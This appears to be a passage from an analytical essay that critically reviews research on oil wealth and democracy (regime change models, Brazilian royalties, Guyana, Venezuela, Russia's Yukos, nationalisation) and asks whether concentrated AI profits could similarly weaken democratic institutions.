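| Oil income / GDP | −6.56 (1.94) | +5.94 (2.42) | −0.62 |
| All resource income / GDP | −5.13 (1.50) | +4.88 (2.03) | −0.25 |

Wiens and colleagues estimate that if oil's share of GDP rises by 10 percentage points, an autocracy's odds of being democratic the next year fall by almost half. A democracy's odds of remaining one fall by about 6%, which they cannot distinguish from no effect.

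They illustrate the size of the effect with Egypt, as a country with low dependence, and Saudi Arabia, as one with high dependence. Each starts with a 5% chance of being democratic the following year. If resources double from 5% to 10% of GDP, the chance for a country like Egypt falls by 24%, to 3.8%. If they double from 25% to 50%, the chance for a country like Saudi Arabia falls by 72%, to 1.4%. (The article prints 1.9%, which does not match its own 72%.)

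Wiens and colleagues also estimate that if Saudi dependence rose by a tenth and stayed there, the country's chance of being a democracy ten years later would fall by 55%. That figure is unreliable because, to add up the effects of successive years, they treat the coefficient on last year's regime, 0.88, as the share of an effect that carries over from one year to the next. The coefficient is not a share in a model of probabilities. In the oil-only version it is 2.13, which, read that way, would make the effect more than double every year.

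A simpler calculation gives a much smaller result. By their own estimate, the rise in dependence would cut Saudi Arabia's yearly chance of becoming democratic from 5% to 4.4%. If it stayed at 4.4%, the chance of becoming democratic within ten years would be about 36% instead of 40%.

### How much weight the result can bear

In this kind of model, country fixed effects remove every country that never changed regime. Here that excludes 58 permanent autocracies and 25 permanent democracies, half the countries. Wiens and colleagues reasonably object that this discards the dictatorships that oil may have preserved.

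They use random effects instead, which keep all the countries in the analysis but assume that lasting differences between them are unrelated to their oil. That assumption is hard to believe for the Gulf monarchies, some of which may owe their independence to oil. The fitted model also attributes almost none of the variation to lasting differences between countries. In practice, it compares Saudi Arabia with other autocracies of similar income and growth, so anything else that sets Saudi Arabia apart could be mistaken for an effect of oil.

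Wiens and colleagues tested whether fixed effects would have given systematically different estimates and found no sign that they would. Their results were also similar when they added an indicator for the Middle East. Both checks help, but the first can miss a real difference when the estimates are imprecise, and its fixed-effects estimates come only from countries that changed regime. They also report similar results before and after 1979, which fits poorly with the evidence that oil began to matter around 1980.

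The estimate for democracies is less precise than "no effect" suggests. The standard errors in the table imply a standard error of about 1.4 for oil's effect in democracies, if the estimates for autocracies and democracies are roughly independent. A 10-point rise in oil's share of GDP could then change a democracy's odds of surviving the year by anything from a 29% fall to a 25% rise. A typical democracy in the model has about a 1% chance of falling in any year. The worst case would raise that to 1.4% and cut its chance of surviving 50 years from about 61% to 49%. The model does give good evidence that the effect is weaker in democracies than in autocracies.

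Even that applies only to democracies that depend modestly on resources. By Wiens and colleagues' figures, the most resource-dependent democracy is Norway, where resources averaged 7.3% of GDP, so their estimates for highly dependent democracies don't correspond to any country that has existed.

Some earlier studies disagree with Wiens and colleagues. By their account, Benjamin Smith (2004) and Kevin Morrison (2009) found that resource wealth stabilises democracies as well as autocracies, while Ross's 2012 book found that since 1980 oil has endangered democracies too, though only poor ones. Smith and Morrison counted any move of three points on the Polity scale, in either direction, as a change of regime, so their results are weak evidence about democratic collapse in particular. Ross estimated separate models for autocracies and democracies, which does not show whether the difference between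 them could be due to chance. Kevin Tsui's 2011 study of oil discoveries supports Wiens and colleagues, since it found that larger discoveries slowed democratisation in autocracies but did no such harm in democracies.

### Which institutions protect a democracy?

If democracies resist the effect, something about them must protect them. Schmoll and Swenson argue in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers have paid too little attention to how institutions provide this protection.

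Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied how democracy changed in 12 developing countries after the peak of oil discoveries, the year after which new finds began to decline. They compared each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of countries without a comparable oil event, chosen to match the country's record before the peak. Colombia's, for example, was 88% Spain, with small shares of Zambia, Tanzania and Nepal. On average, democracy scores ended up 8% lower than those of the synthetic controls.

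The study's evidence that strong democracies are safe comes from only two countries, India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic and showed no statistically clear loss. Malaysia, the next most democratic, was left out because no combination of other countries matched its past well enough. Colombia's score also settled at 7 on the scale from −10 to 10, while that of its synthetic control rose above 9. Masi and Ricciuti could not rule out chance as the reason for the gap, but that does not prove Colombia was unaffected.

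Some of the comparisons for autocracies are weak as well. The synthetic Vietnam, mostly a mixture of Bulgaria and Mali, became democratic by the mid-1990s. It is hard to believe that Vietnam's Communist Party would have given up power if the country had had no oil.

Brazil offers a much better test, though of a smaller question. A 1997 law divides oil royalties among municipalities by a formula based on the location of the wells, the world oil price and population. For offshore wells, the shares depend on lines drawn out to sea from each municipality's coast, so mayors cannot increase them. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) followed 939 municipalities through the elections of 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2012. They isolated each municipality's royalties from offshore oil, which affects most local economies only through the municipal budget.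 This largely avoids the problem that governments can choose how much oil to extract.

They measured the strength of local institutions by how much tax a municipality collected in 2000 as a share of its GDP. Where this share was one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation rise in royalties raised the incumbent's chance of re-election by 6.5 percentage points. The average chance was about 30%. Where the share was one standard deviation above average, royalties had no detectable effect on re-election.

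More frequent re-election is not bad in itself, especially in Brazil, where mayors usually lose. But in the weaker municipalities, royalties also led to more spending on administration, more municipal jobs and higher turnout, with no sign of extra spending on health or education. Bhavnani and colleagues infer that mayors were using jobs and favours to win votes. They matched a 2010 survey to the royalty data and found that, among the weaker municipalities, people in those with higher royalties were more likely to report that a candidate or party had offered them something for their vote. They also expected campaign spending to rise, but the increase was not statistically clear.

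All of these towns kept holding elections, which a mayor could not have abolished. The study therefore does not contradict Wiens and colleagues. It concerns how a windfall can make incumbents harder to remove in a democracy that survives, which their yes-or-no measure misses.

Tax collection is an ambiguous measure of institutions, however. Bhavnani and colleagues treat it as a sign of capable government and show that it is correlated with local councils and transparency laws, which help residents supervise the mayor. But it also measures how much residents pay. If people who pay more tax watch the mayor more closely, part of the protection comes from the leverage that paying taxes gives them, and that part might disappear if they no longer had incomes to tax.

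### Norway and Guyana

Norway found its large oilfields in the late 1960s, when it was already a rich democracy with a competent civil service. Karl, quoted by Bhavnani and colleagues, argues that its institutions limited the scramble for oil money and that its government "felt no strong need for a qualitatively new revenue base". The rest of the economy continued to fund most state spending.

Norway's democracy survived its early oil years without the oil fund that many people credit for its survival. The fund invests the state's petroleum income abroad and limits how much of it the government spends each year. It may have improved economic policy, but parliament did not set it up until 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. Norway had by then been an oil-producing democracy for more than two decades.

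Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, had much weaker institutions when ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015. The government lost a vote of no confidence in December 2018 and delayed the required election for over a year. Oil production began a few months before the election was held in March 2020. The government lost, but officials altered the count, and President David Granger conceded only after five months.

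Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, think oil had little to do with this, even though the timing fits a resource curse. Guyanese people vote largely along ethnic lines, and the party list with the most votes takes the presidency outright. Granger's party had rigged elections decades earlier and had often refused to accept defeat. Most of the politicians, officials and experts they interviewed thought that oil might have made office more attractive but was not the root cause. A former auditor general said the same thing would have happened without oil.

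Their historical explanation of what happened in 2020 is persuasive, but it is too early to say how oil will affect Guyana. They point out that public employment barely rose, from 22% of the workforce in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021. Production started only in December 2019, so that comparison mostly covers years without oil money. Oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue.

Guyana also shows how little a fund can do by itself. Granger's government created one in 2019 with tight limits on spending. Two years later the next government rewrote the law, and in 2024 it raised the limits sharply. Swenson and Schmoll quote earlier researchers who wrote that such arrangements "may work only when they are not needed". Timor-Leste spent far more than its fund's rules allowed, and its democracy grew stronger over the same period. Parties that accept defeat and courts that can make them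 do so are more likely to protect a democracy than a fund is.

### Venezuela, where oil helped democracy and then its opponent

Venezuela is the best case for the view that oil can support a democracy, but it is also hard to reconcile with the view that existing democracies are safe. Karl wrote *Petroleum and Political Pacts* (1982) while Venezuela was still a model for the region.

On her account, oil first supported the dictatorship of Juan Vicente Gómez. It rose from 2% of exports in 1920 to 91% in 1935 and paid for a national army, a loyal bureaucracy and effective repression. But it ruined farming, whose share of GDP fell from a third in the mid-1920s to less than a tenth by 1950. Landowners sold their estates to oil companies and went into trade and finance, while peasants left for the towns. Venezuela therefore lacked the powerful rural elite that sustained conservative parties elsewhere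 in Latin America, and had a growing urban middle class that supported reform.

When the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fell in 1958, Venezuela's main parties made a series of pacts. They agreed to respect the election result and share out government posts whoever won. They also promised businesses that the state would not expropriate them, and gave unions the right to organise. Oil let the government satisfy both groups by charging the lowest taxes on the continent while supporting its highest wages. Karl warned that the pacts assumed the oil money would never run out.

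In *Crude Democracy*, Dunning observes that Venezuelan democracy survived the 1960s and 1970s, when coups overthrew one elected government after another in South America, but became unstable after oil revenue plunged in the 1980s. Two coup attempts followed in 1992, and the oil price was extremely low when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. Dunning concludes that oil income and democratic stability rose and fell together in twentieth-century Venezuela.

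The years that followed do not fit that pattern. According to *The Chávez Revolution in Perspective* (2016), Chávez turned a frail but pluralistic democracy into a hybrid regime, in which opponents could still compete in elections but checks on the president no longer worked. He had wide electoral support, and oil income was very high at the time. Even earlier, many writers who had once called oil and the pacts a blessing had come to think them a disadvantage, according to *Recent Venezuelan Political Studies*, a review of seven books.

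Both the bust and the boom are consistent with a democracy that had come to depend on oil to keep its supporters loyal. When the money ran short, the old parties lost support. The next boom benefited Chávez, who wanted to weaken the checks on his power. One country's history is not enough to prove this, and Chávez might have done the same with less money. But Venezuela had been a democracy for 40 years when he took office, so a long record of elections does not guarantee that a democracy will survive.

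### Would AI profits reassure the rich?

Dunning argues that oil can protect democracy by giving the rich less to fear from it. In his basic model, a poor majority decides how to spend the oil money and how heavily to tax the rich, who then decide whether to back a coup. Oil makes a coup more tempting because whoever holds power controls the oil money. But it also reduces a democratic government's need to tax the rich, which gives them less reason to back a coup.

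Suppose that, without oil, the majority would tax the rich 40 units of income a year. A coup would save the rich those 40 units, so they will back one if they expect to lose less than that from it, counting the risk of prison or exile. Now suppose the state receives 50 units a year from oil, and the majority cuts the tax to 10. If the rich could keep only 20 units of the oil money after paying soldiers and supporters, a coup would be worth 30 to them, including the 10 saved in tax, and democracy would be safer than before. If they could keep 45, a coup would be worth 55, and democracy would be in more danger.

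The reassuring effect should be strongest where private wealth is very unequal, because the rich there have the most to fear from taxation. Dunning thinks this explains why oil and other minerals are associated with democracy in Latin America, and he finds supporting evidence in Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador and Venezuela, and also in Botswana.

Dunning's argument works because oil money goes to the state, while the rich get their income from other sources. Profits from AI would go first to the owners of AI companies, who are rich. Suppose the 50 units are now AI profits and belong to shareholders. The state has no new income to replace taxes. Voters who have lost wages to automation will want a share of the profits, and the majority might take 30 of the 50 on top of the 40 it would have taken anyway. A coup, or any quieter way of taking tax policy out of voters' control, would then be worth 70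 to the rich instead of 40, so by the same logic AI profits would make democracy less safe.

That conclusion depends on who owns the AI. A government that owned a large stake in AI companies, or taxed the profits they earn abroad, would be more like an oil state and would have less need to tax other wealthy people. Oil revenue can reassure the rich as a group, but AI revenue might lead property developers and retailers to welcome democracy while the owners of AI companies resisted it.

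### Where AI rents arise

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, and most of their closest rivals are in China. Much of the remaining AI rent goes to firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. All of these except China are democracies, whereas oil money often went to governments that had never faced a free election.

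The finding of Wiens and colleagues therefore suggests that AI profits would make a transition to democracy in China even less likely than it already is, because a state that could live off AI would have even less reason to share power. For the other main AI power, the United States, the finding gives no particular reason to expect democracy to collapse.

The evidence gives more support to milder fears about America. The Brazilian evidence suggests that new money can entrench incumbents without ending elections, and the AI-rent argument concerns citizens' influence as much as democracy's formal survival. But Brazilian mayors received the royalties directly, while an American president would not receive a private AI company's profits. The nearest equivalent would be a government that taxed those profits heavily and had wide freedom to decide who benefited.

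### Institutions that still had workers behind them

Proponents of the AI-rent argument have a good reply to the case of Norway. They can say that the country kept its democracy because it still needed its citizens. Oil was a modest part of the economy, and people had to staff the hospitals, build the ships and pay most of the taxes. If AI did nearly all of this work, citizens would have much less power to defend the same constitution.

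The oil evidence cannot refute this, because it includes no democracy whose institutions survived after its citizens' labour lost its value. Some of it even supports the reply. Venezuela already depended on oil in 1958, but its rulers still needed people's work and obedience. In January, a general strike helped to bring down Pérez Jiménez when the army refused to suppress it. In July, when officers attempted a coup against the new government, business leaders threatened to shut down commerce and industry, and 300,000 people went into the streets of Caracas.

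But institutions do not depend only on workers. In Guyana, a ruling from the Caribbean Court of Justice and pressure from neighbouring countries, Britain, Canada and the United States did much to make Granger give up office. Venezuela's pacts held for decades partly because the largest party deliberately shared power with its rivals, giving them a reason to defend the system. Rival companies, parties and regions may still want courts and elections to settle their disputes even if none of them needs many workers.

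A democracy that survived in this way might give ordinary people less say over economic policy. The Venezuelan parties settled the main economic questions among themselves before the first election and excluded the Communists from the agreement. Voters could change the government, but they had little influence over how the country would divide its wealth. A similar bargain among the owners of AI could leave elections in place but settle in advance most of what voters would want to decide.

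The reply therefore refutes the claim that Norway proves good institutions are enough, but it does not show that such institutions would fail. Norway's experience is most relevant while AI profits are large but most people still work, and it becomes less relevant as automation advances.

### Democracies that are already weakening

Wiens and colleagues classified each country as either a democracy or not, and found that democracies were protected from harm by resource revenues. An eroding democracy still counts as a democracy in this classification until it falls. Swenson and Schmoll point out that nobody knows how democratic a country must be to escape harm. When Guyana found oil, it was far less democratic than Norway had been in the 1960s, but about as democratic as Botswana was when it found diamonds in 1967, and Botswana's democracy survived.

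They count a democracy as consolidated only if virtually everyone active in politics thinks a return to autocracy is highly improbable. Guyana failed this test in 2015, when its main parties suspected each other of authoritarian plans. The United States would have trouble passing it today. Donald Trump refused to accept his defeat in 2020, and in January 2021 his supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was confirming the result. Courts had rejected the legal challenges, Congress finished the count that night, and the new president took office on the appointed day. But a large part of the country no longer takes the survival of American institutions for granted.

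The wealth and age of American democracy should help protect it. Ross found that oil endangered only poor democracies, and older democracies fall less often than young ones. But Venezuela shows that an older democracy can still fall, and the Brazilian results suggest that windfalls do most harm where checks on those in office are already weak. Norway in 1969 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in an eroding democracy. None of these studies measures the effect of a windfall on a rich democracy in decline, so we don't know how much of Norway's protection such a country would lose. The United States would also lack one of Guyana's safeguards, because no foreign court or government could put as much pressure on an American president who refused to leave office.

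## Does it matter who owns the resource and collects the profit?

Oil can free a ruler from his citizens only if the ruler gets the money. For much of the twentieth century, foreign companies kept a large part of the profits from oil in the developing world. Some political scientists think this is why oil did so little visible harm to democracy at the time.

### How governments took over the oil

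Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, dominated the oil trade. They owned or controlled the subsidiaries that pumped the oil in most exporting countries, and controlled shipping and marketing. Andersen and Ross describe how the companies kept most of the rent through favourable contracts and transfer pricing, which means selling to another branch of the same company at a price the company chooses. If an Iraqi subsidiary sold a barrel worth $3 to a London branch of the same company for $2, a dollar of profit moved to London, where Iraq could not tax it.

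In the 1960s and 1970s, demand for oil outgrew new discoveries, and exporting countries began to act together through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Their governments renegotiated contracts with oil companies and then seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. Qatar, Ecuador and the United Arab Emirates founded state companies to manage the seized assets. Governments that seized nothing also got better terms, because companies feared losing their assets. Andersen and Ross quote an estimate by Bernard Mommer that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

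A government that sells its own oil no longer depends on taxes and royalties from a foreign company. It can also hand out jobs and contracts through the state oil company and keep the payments secret. Andersen and Ross think these powers helped oil-rich autocrats stay in power after 1980.

They cannot prove it, because many takeovers lasted five or ten years and are hard to date, so they gave every country the same break date. The price of oil also roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, from about $3 a barrel to about $12, and that could explain the change as well. Suppose a barrel costs $1 to produce. A government with half the profit gets $1 at the old price, and a government with 98% gets $10.78 at the new one. The higher price alone would have raised the government's income to $5.50 a barrel, and the larger share alone would have raised it to $1.96. In this example the price matters more than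 the change of ownership, although governments that controlled their wells could also hold back oil to push up the price.

Scholars disagree about when the takeovers happened. Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012), in *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, date the start of the wave to the early 1960s and report that states owned more than three-quarters of the developing world's petroleum sectors less than a decade later. The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi counts only cases in which the state took over production, about 60 between 1900 and 2020. John Duffield notes in a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Sarah Bauerle Danzman that these were spread fairly evenly from 1935 to 2015, with slightly more in the mid-1970s. If control of production is what makes oil harmful, the harm should have begun at different times in different countries. Researchers could test that by replacing the single break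 date used for all countries with Mahdavi's dates.

Countries whose oil production declined provide some support for the ownership account. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak of production. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, when falling production was more likely to cost the government money. But dictatorships were also falling more often after 1980, so the difference does not isolate the effect of ownership.

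### Four kinds of owner

In *Oil is Not a Curse*, Jones Luong and Weinthal argue that mineral-rich countries suffer because of the ownership structure they choose, not because of the minerals. They distinguish four structures and find at least one example of each among the five oil and gas producers that emerged from the Soviet Union.

| Owner | Who controls production | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State, with control | The state company | Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
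| State, without control | Mainly foreign investors, under contract | Azerbaijan |
| Private, domestic | Companies owned by citizens | Russia in the 1990s |
| Private, foreign | Foreign companies | Kazakhstan |

All five countries inherited Soviet institutions, which makes them easier to compare than Norway and Congo, for example. In *State Ownership with Control versus Private Domestic Ownership* (2012), Jones Luong and Weinthal trace a state's fiscal regime, meaning the rules by which it taxes and spends, to how hard the rules are to negotiate and enforce, what people expect from the state, and how much power each side has. Officials who control a state oil company can take money from it without a written rule. Private domestic owners want protection from arbitrary demands, and the government wants a steady income from them, so both can gain from a clear tax law.

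Weinthal and Jones Luong argue that state control produced weak fiscal regimes in Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, while private domestic ownership produced a much stronger one in Russia, which adopted a new tax code and then, in 2004, an oil savings fund. They had already argued in a 2006 article that private domestic ownership fosters institutions that constrain a country's leaders.

However, a country can have a good tax code without being democratic. All five countries have authoritarian governments today, whichever ownership structure they chose in the 1990s. Private domestic ownership also has the least evidence behind it, because only a handful of developing countries tried it in the twentieth century. The argument therefore relies heavily on Russia, and in *Response to Miriam R. Lowi's review of Oil Is Not a Curse* (2013), Jones Luong and Weinthal note that Lowi questioned whether Russia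 belongs in the category.

### Yukos

Lowi had reason to ask, because private ownership of Russia's oil companies was nearly complete by the early 2000s but did not last. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos and then Russia's richest man, financed opposition parties, and his company lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes. Police arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities then demanded billions of dollars that Yukos could not pay, and in December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main production unit. An unknown company won, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. In 2005 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom bought another large private producer, Sibneft.

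Before any of this, taxes on private oil companies had already made the Russian state stronger. In 2000 the government collected resource rent worth 5.1% of GDP, less than a quarter of the 21.7% total, according to *Ambivalence of Power in the Twenty-First-Century Economy*. The Wilson Center's *Wheel of Fortune*, which summarises a talk by the Russia scholar Thane Gustafson, says a boom in oil tax revenue then filled the budget and helped to rebuild central power. Gustafson concluded that privatisation had made the new owners rich but had not secured the industry's freedom from state control.

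According to Logvinenko (2018), owners had tried to protect themselves by selling minority stakes to foreigners, which made expropriation more damaging for whoever was in power. Yukos had foreign shareholders too. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded its former majority owners about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

Jones Luong and Weinthal could reply that their theory concerns the tax code and the savings fund, which both outlasted Yukos. That is a fair defence of their finding about tax, but it does not make private ownership a durable safeguard for democracy, because a company's property depends on the same courts that protect opposition parties. When those courts are losing their independence, citizens need other safeguards, and private ownership may fail too.

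### Why rulers nationalise

Mahdavi (2020) argues in *Power Grab* that insecure rulers are more likely than secure ones to seize foreign oil companies. Private companies usually run oilfields more efficiently, so a ruler who expects to stay in office for decades does better to leave them in charge and collect a share. A ruler who may fall next year needs money now, and taking over production is the fastest way to get it. In Mahdavi's account, rulers usually seize companies after learning that another government has got a better deal. He told Drake (2020), in *Rigged States*, that a national oil company's first objective is to serve its leaders' political strategy, ahead of profit.

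The book chapter *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival* (an NOC is a national oil company) finds that nationalisation increases the state's share of oil revenue and makes both leaders and regimes more likely to survive. If mainly weak rulers nationalise, simply comparing them with other rulers should make nationalisation look bad for survival, so a positive result is more convincing. But a government that can run an oil industry probably has capable officials, who might have kept it in power without nationalisation.

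Bauerle Danzman offers another reason why weak rulers nationalise more often. An oil company may give way to a strong ruler's demands because it expects to deal with him for years, but refuse a weak ruler's, hoping he will soon lose power. The weak ruler must then choose between a bad contract and expropriation. If so, nationalisation is still a sign of weakness, but the ruler did not necessarily prefer it.

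Iran shows the limits of owning the wells. The Shah took over production in 1973, but Western companies still controlled most sales abroad. According to Mahdavi, the Shah could not keep oil profits stable, which contributed to his fall in 1979.

An insecure government that seized an AI company would face a similar difficulty. It would have the offices, data centres and models, but it might lose the engineers and foreign customers, and it would need a steady supply of new chips. Slaski (2021), in *Authoritarianism and Nationalizing Natural Resources*, also doubts that governments can repeat the seizures of the 1970s, because sanctions and investment law are stronger now. Those obstacles matter less to the United States than to a small country, because the United States imposes many of the sanctions.

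### Only cheap oil

Studies of oil and democracy have mostly measured what a country's oil sells for, in total or per head. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, object that the theory is about profit. Suppose two countries each sell $5,000 worth of oil per head at $70 a barrel. If a barrel costs $10 to produce in one and $60 in the other, the profits, or rents, are about $4,290 and $710 per head. A study that measures sales would give both countries the same figure.

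Brooks and Kurtz used data on more than 3,800 large oilfields between 1980 and 2012 to estimate how difficult each country's oil was to extract. Where extraction was cheap, more oil was associated with less democracy, as the resource curse predicts. The association disappeared as oil became harder to extract, and it may have reversed slightly where extraction was hardest.

One would expect this result if rent harms democracy, but geography could also explain part of it. Much of the world's cheapest oil lies around the Persian Gulf, where several monarchies may be independent states because of it. Much of the most difficult oil lies under the North Sea or in Canada's tar sands, and the countries with the money and skills to extract it were often rich democracies already. The finding is good evidence against using revenue as a measure of rent, but weaker evidence that cheap oil itself caused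 dictatorship.

### Who earns the AI profits in 2026

AI revenue and AI rent are just as different. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, so it kept 56 cents of every dollar it took in. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

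Neither figure measures rent exactly. Part of Nvidia's income is a normal return on its investors' money, and net income can include gains on investments. Anthropic's costs include developing models that it has not yet sold, so its existing models may earn more than they cost to run. But these adjustments are far too small to reverse the contrast. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, so much of what its customers paid went to the owners of data centres, who buy chips. Anthropic is in roughly the position of an oil country in 1960, with a valuable product but a supplier or middleman who collects most of the profit.

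Even Nvidia's profit is small beside the budget of a large state. Four such quarters would bring in $261 billion, about 5% of the roughly $5.2 trillion that the US federal government collected in fiscal 2025. Even if the government took all of that profit, it would still depend on its taxpayers for nearly everything it spends. The AI-rent argument is about much larger profits that do not exist yet.

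Competition could keep AI developers from ever earning them. Suppose that a customer can buy a cheap model at price *p* that completes a fraction *q* of tasks, or a better one that completes a fraction *Q*. Each failure costs the customer *h* to repair. The most the customer will pay for the better model is then

highest price = *p* + (*Q* − *q*) × *h*

The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Amazon's Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in a coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If a task costs $1 with the cheap model and a failure costs $100 to repair, the better model is worth up to $21 a task to a customer. If the better model costs $5 a task to run, its developer can earn a surplus of up to $16. If the cheap model then improves to 80%, the most the developer can charge falls to $6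 and the surplus to $1.

Ergo is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Companies that host such models compete, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of running it, and most of the gain goes to customers. Some goes to chipmakers and electricity suppliers, because every model needs their products. Their rents could grow as AI becomes cheaper and people use more of it. *The Intelligence Curse* also predicts that landowners and energy companies will do well.

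An AI developer's lead can therefore run out much faster than an oilfield. But the lead could last if the company's models speed up its own research so much that rivals never catch up. In that case AI would resemble cheap oil, and the rents would go to whoever owned the company or could tax it.

### Four ways to divide the profit

If governments left large AI profits in private hands and taxed them lightly, the closest oil evidence would be from before the 1970s, when foreign companies such as the Seven Sisters kept much of the profit. That evidence shows no general harm to democracy, and it would be somewhat reassuring that rulers had no new money to spend. But host governments could expel the oil companies with public support, whereas an American AI company can finance candidates at home and employs their constituents.

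Countries that import AI would have less to bargain with than oil states had. Once an oil company has paid for wells and pipelines, it cannot take them away, so the government can demand better terms. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain. An AI company can serve Kenyan customers from data centres in Virginia, so Kenya has nothing to nationalise, although it can still tax or restrict sales.

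Heavy taxes on private companies would bring the ruler's income closer to that of an oil state after the 1970s. The oil evidence cannot show whether this would be safer than state ownership, because it does not separate the effect of the amount of money from the effect of secrecy and patronage inside state companies. If the amount of money does the harm, the legal owner hardly matters, but if secrecy and patronage do, a published tax that a legislature controls should be much safer. Jones Luong and Weinthal's work favours private owners, but in Russia taxes on private companies helped to rebuild the state that took Yukos. Guyana's oil is also in private hands, but that could not protect its democracy from the older political conflicts that Swenson and Schmoll blame for the 2020 crisis.

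The oil findings are most worrying for state ownership, because taking over production seems to help rulers survive. But a government can benefit from a company without running it. According to Jones Luong and Weinthal, state ownership had much the same bad fiscal effects between the late 1960s and the early 1990s whether or not the state controlled production. China could take over its AI companies far more easily than the United States could, but American state ownership is also possible. In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake like that produces little income, and the oil evidence becomes relevant only if such holdings grow large enough to fund a substantial part of the budget.

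Citizens could instead receive the profits directly. Alaska has done this since 1982 with part of the earnings from its Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 to save some of the state's oil income. Nearly every resident, including children, gets the same yearly payment, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. The money reaches people before politicians can spend it on favours, and it gives almost every voter a reason to watch the fund.

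The dividend is not guaranteed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it to help close a budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year, ruling that the dividend depends on the ordinary budget process like other spending. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore full payments, but the legislature has often paid less than the old formula would give. Voters could punish politicians who cut the dividend because the state still held elections. Alaska therefore offers some evidence that dividends make oil money harder to misuse in a democracy. But an American state cannot easily stop holding elections, so Alaska offers no evidence that dividends would preserve democracy where a ruler wanted to end it.

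Shares would give citizens a legal claim on the companies, which is harder to cancel than a payment in the budget. But people can sell shares. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers, and within a few years managers and financiers controlled most of the valuable firms. A scheme for AI shares would need to stop people from selling their stake, or at least from selling it while they were poor and the shares were cheap.

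### When companies rule

In all four arrangements a government still decides who gets the money. *The Intelligence Curse* also describes a future in which it might not, because AI developers would become "the new rentiers", collecting a share of almost all economic activity and holding economic power that only states have had. The statistics on oil cannot test this possibility, because they are based on the assumption that the government is the ruler, and they measure how people choose or remove it. If elections continued but the companies decided everything important, a country's Polity score might not change.

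Russia is a partial example from the history of oil. In 1995 its government, short of money, let a few bankers acquire large stakes in oil and metal companies cheaply through rigged auctions. The next year the same circle of businessmen financed President Boris Yeltsin's re-election and used their television channels to support him. For a while they had great influence over the government, and some held office in it. Within a decade a new president had jailed one of them and driven others abroad.

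Western oil companies had more success in Iran. After Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh nationalised the industry in 1951, the companies kept most Iranian oil off the world market. This could ruin the government's finances, but the companies relied on states to remove it. Britain and the United States organised the coup that overthrew Mossadegh in 1953, and a consortium of Western companies then took charge of production.

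The English East India Company went further because it had its own army. It won control of Bengal by force, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect the province's taxes. Yukos had money, foreign shareholders and allies in parliament, but the police and prosecutors worked for the state. An AI company that wanted to rule openly would need either its own means of coercion or a government that could no longer operate its police and army without the company's systems.

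## Do citizens lose influence because they are no longer taxed?

To explain oil's political effects, writers on AI rely heavily on the idea that people who pay no tax stop demanding a say in government. A link between oil and autocracy does not confirm this idea, because oil revenue also pays for government jobs and police, and either could keep a ruler in power even if every citizen paid tax.

These explanations make opposite predictions about a government that has both oil and tax income. Suppose two dictators each receive $10 billion a year from oil, and one also collects $10 billion in taxes. If a lack of taxes protects rulers, the dictator who taxes should be in more danger, because people who pay will want something in return. If spending protects rulers, the dictator who taxes should be safer, with twice as much money to spend on supporters and soldiers.

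### Ross's test of the channels

In 2001 Ross tried to estimate how much each possible channel contributed to oil's effect on democracy. He tested one channel at a time, running his statistical model on the same countries with and without it. If oil harms democracy partly through low taxes, its estimated effect should shrink when the model includes taxes.

| Link added to the model | Estimated effect of oil |
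|---|---|
| Share of government revenue from taxes on goods, services, income and profits | 17% smaller |
| Government consumption / GDP | 7% smaller |
| Size of government / GDP | No change |
| Military spending / GNP | 6% smaller |
| Military personnel / labour force | 7% larger |

Taxes made the most difference. A country that drew 50 percentage points more of its revenue from them scored about one point higher on Ross's ten-point scale of democracy. But the effect faded when he allowed two or three years, rather than one, for taxes to have an effect. Ross inferred that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. That is hard to reconcile with the account of European history in which parliaments gained their powers over generations.

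The 17% figure is also hard to interpret. An oil state gets a small share of its revenue from taxes whatever keeps its ruler in power, so the tax share is partly another measure of oil income. The 17% could therefore include some of the effect of patronage and policing. Even if the reductions for taxes, government consumption and military spending could be added together, about 70% of oil's estimated effect would remain unexplained. Ross called these tests "suggestive, not conclusive". In a footnote he reported that oil lost statistical significance when he used fixed effects.

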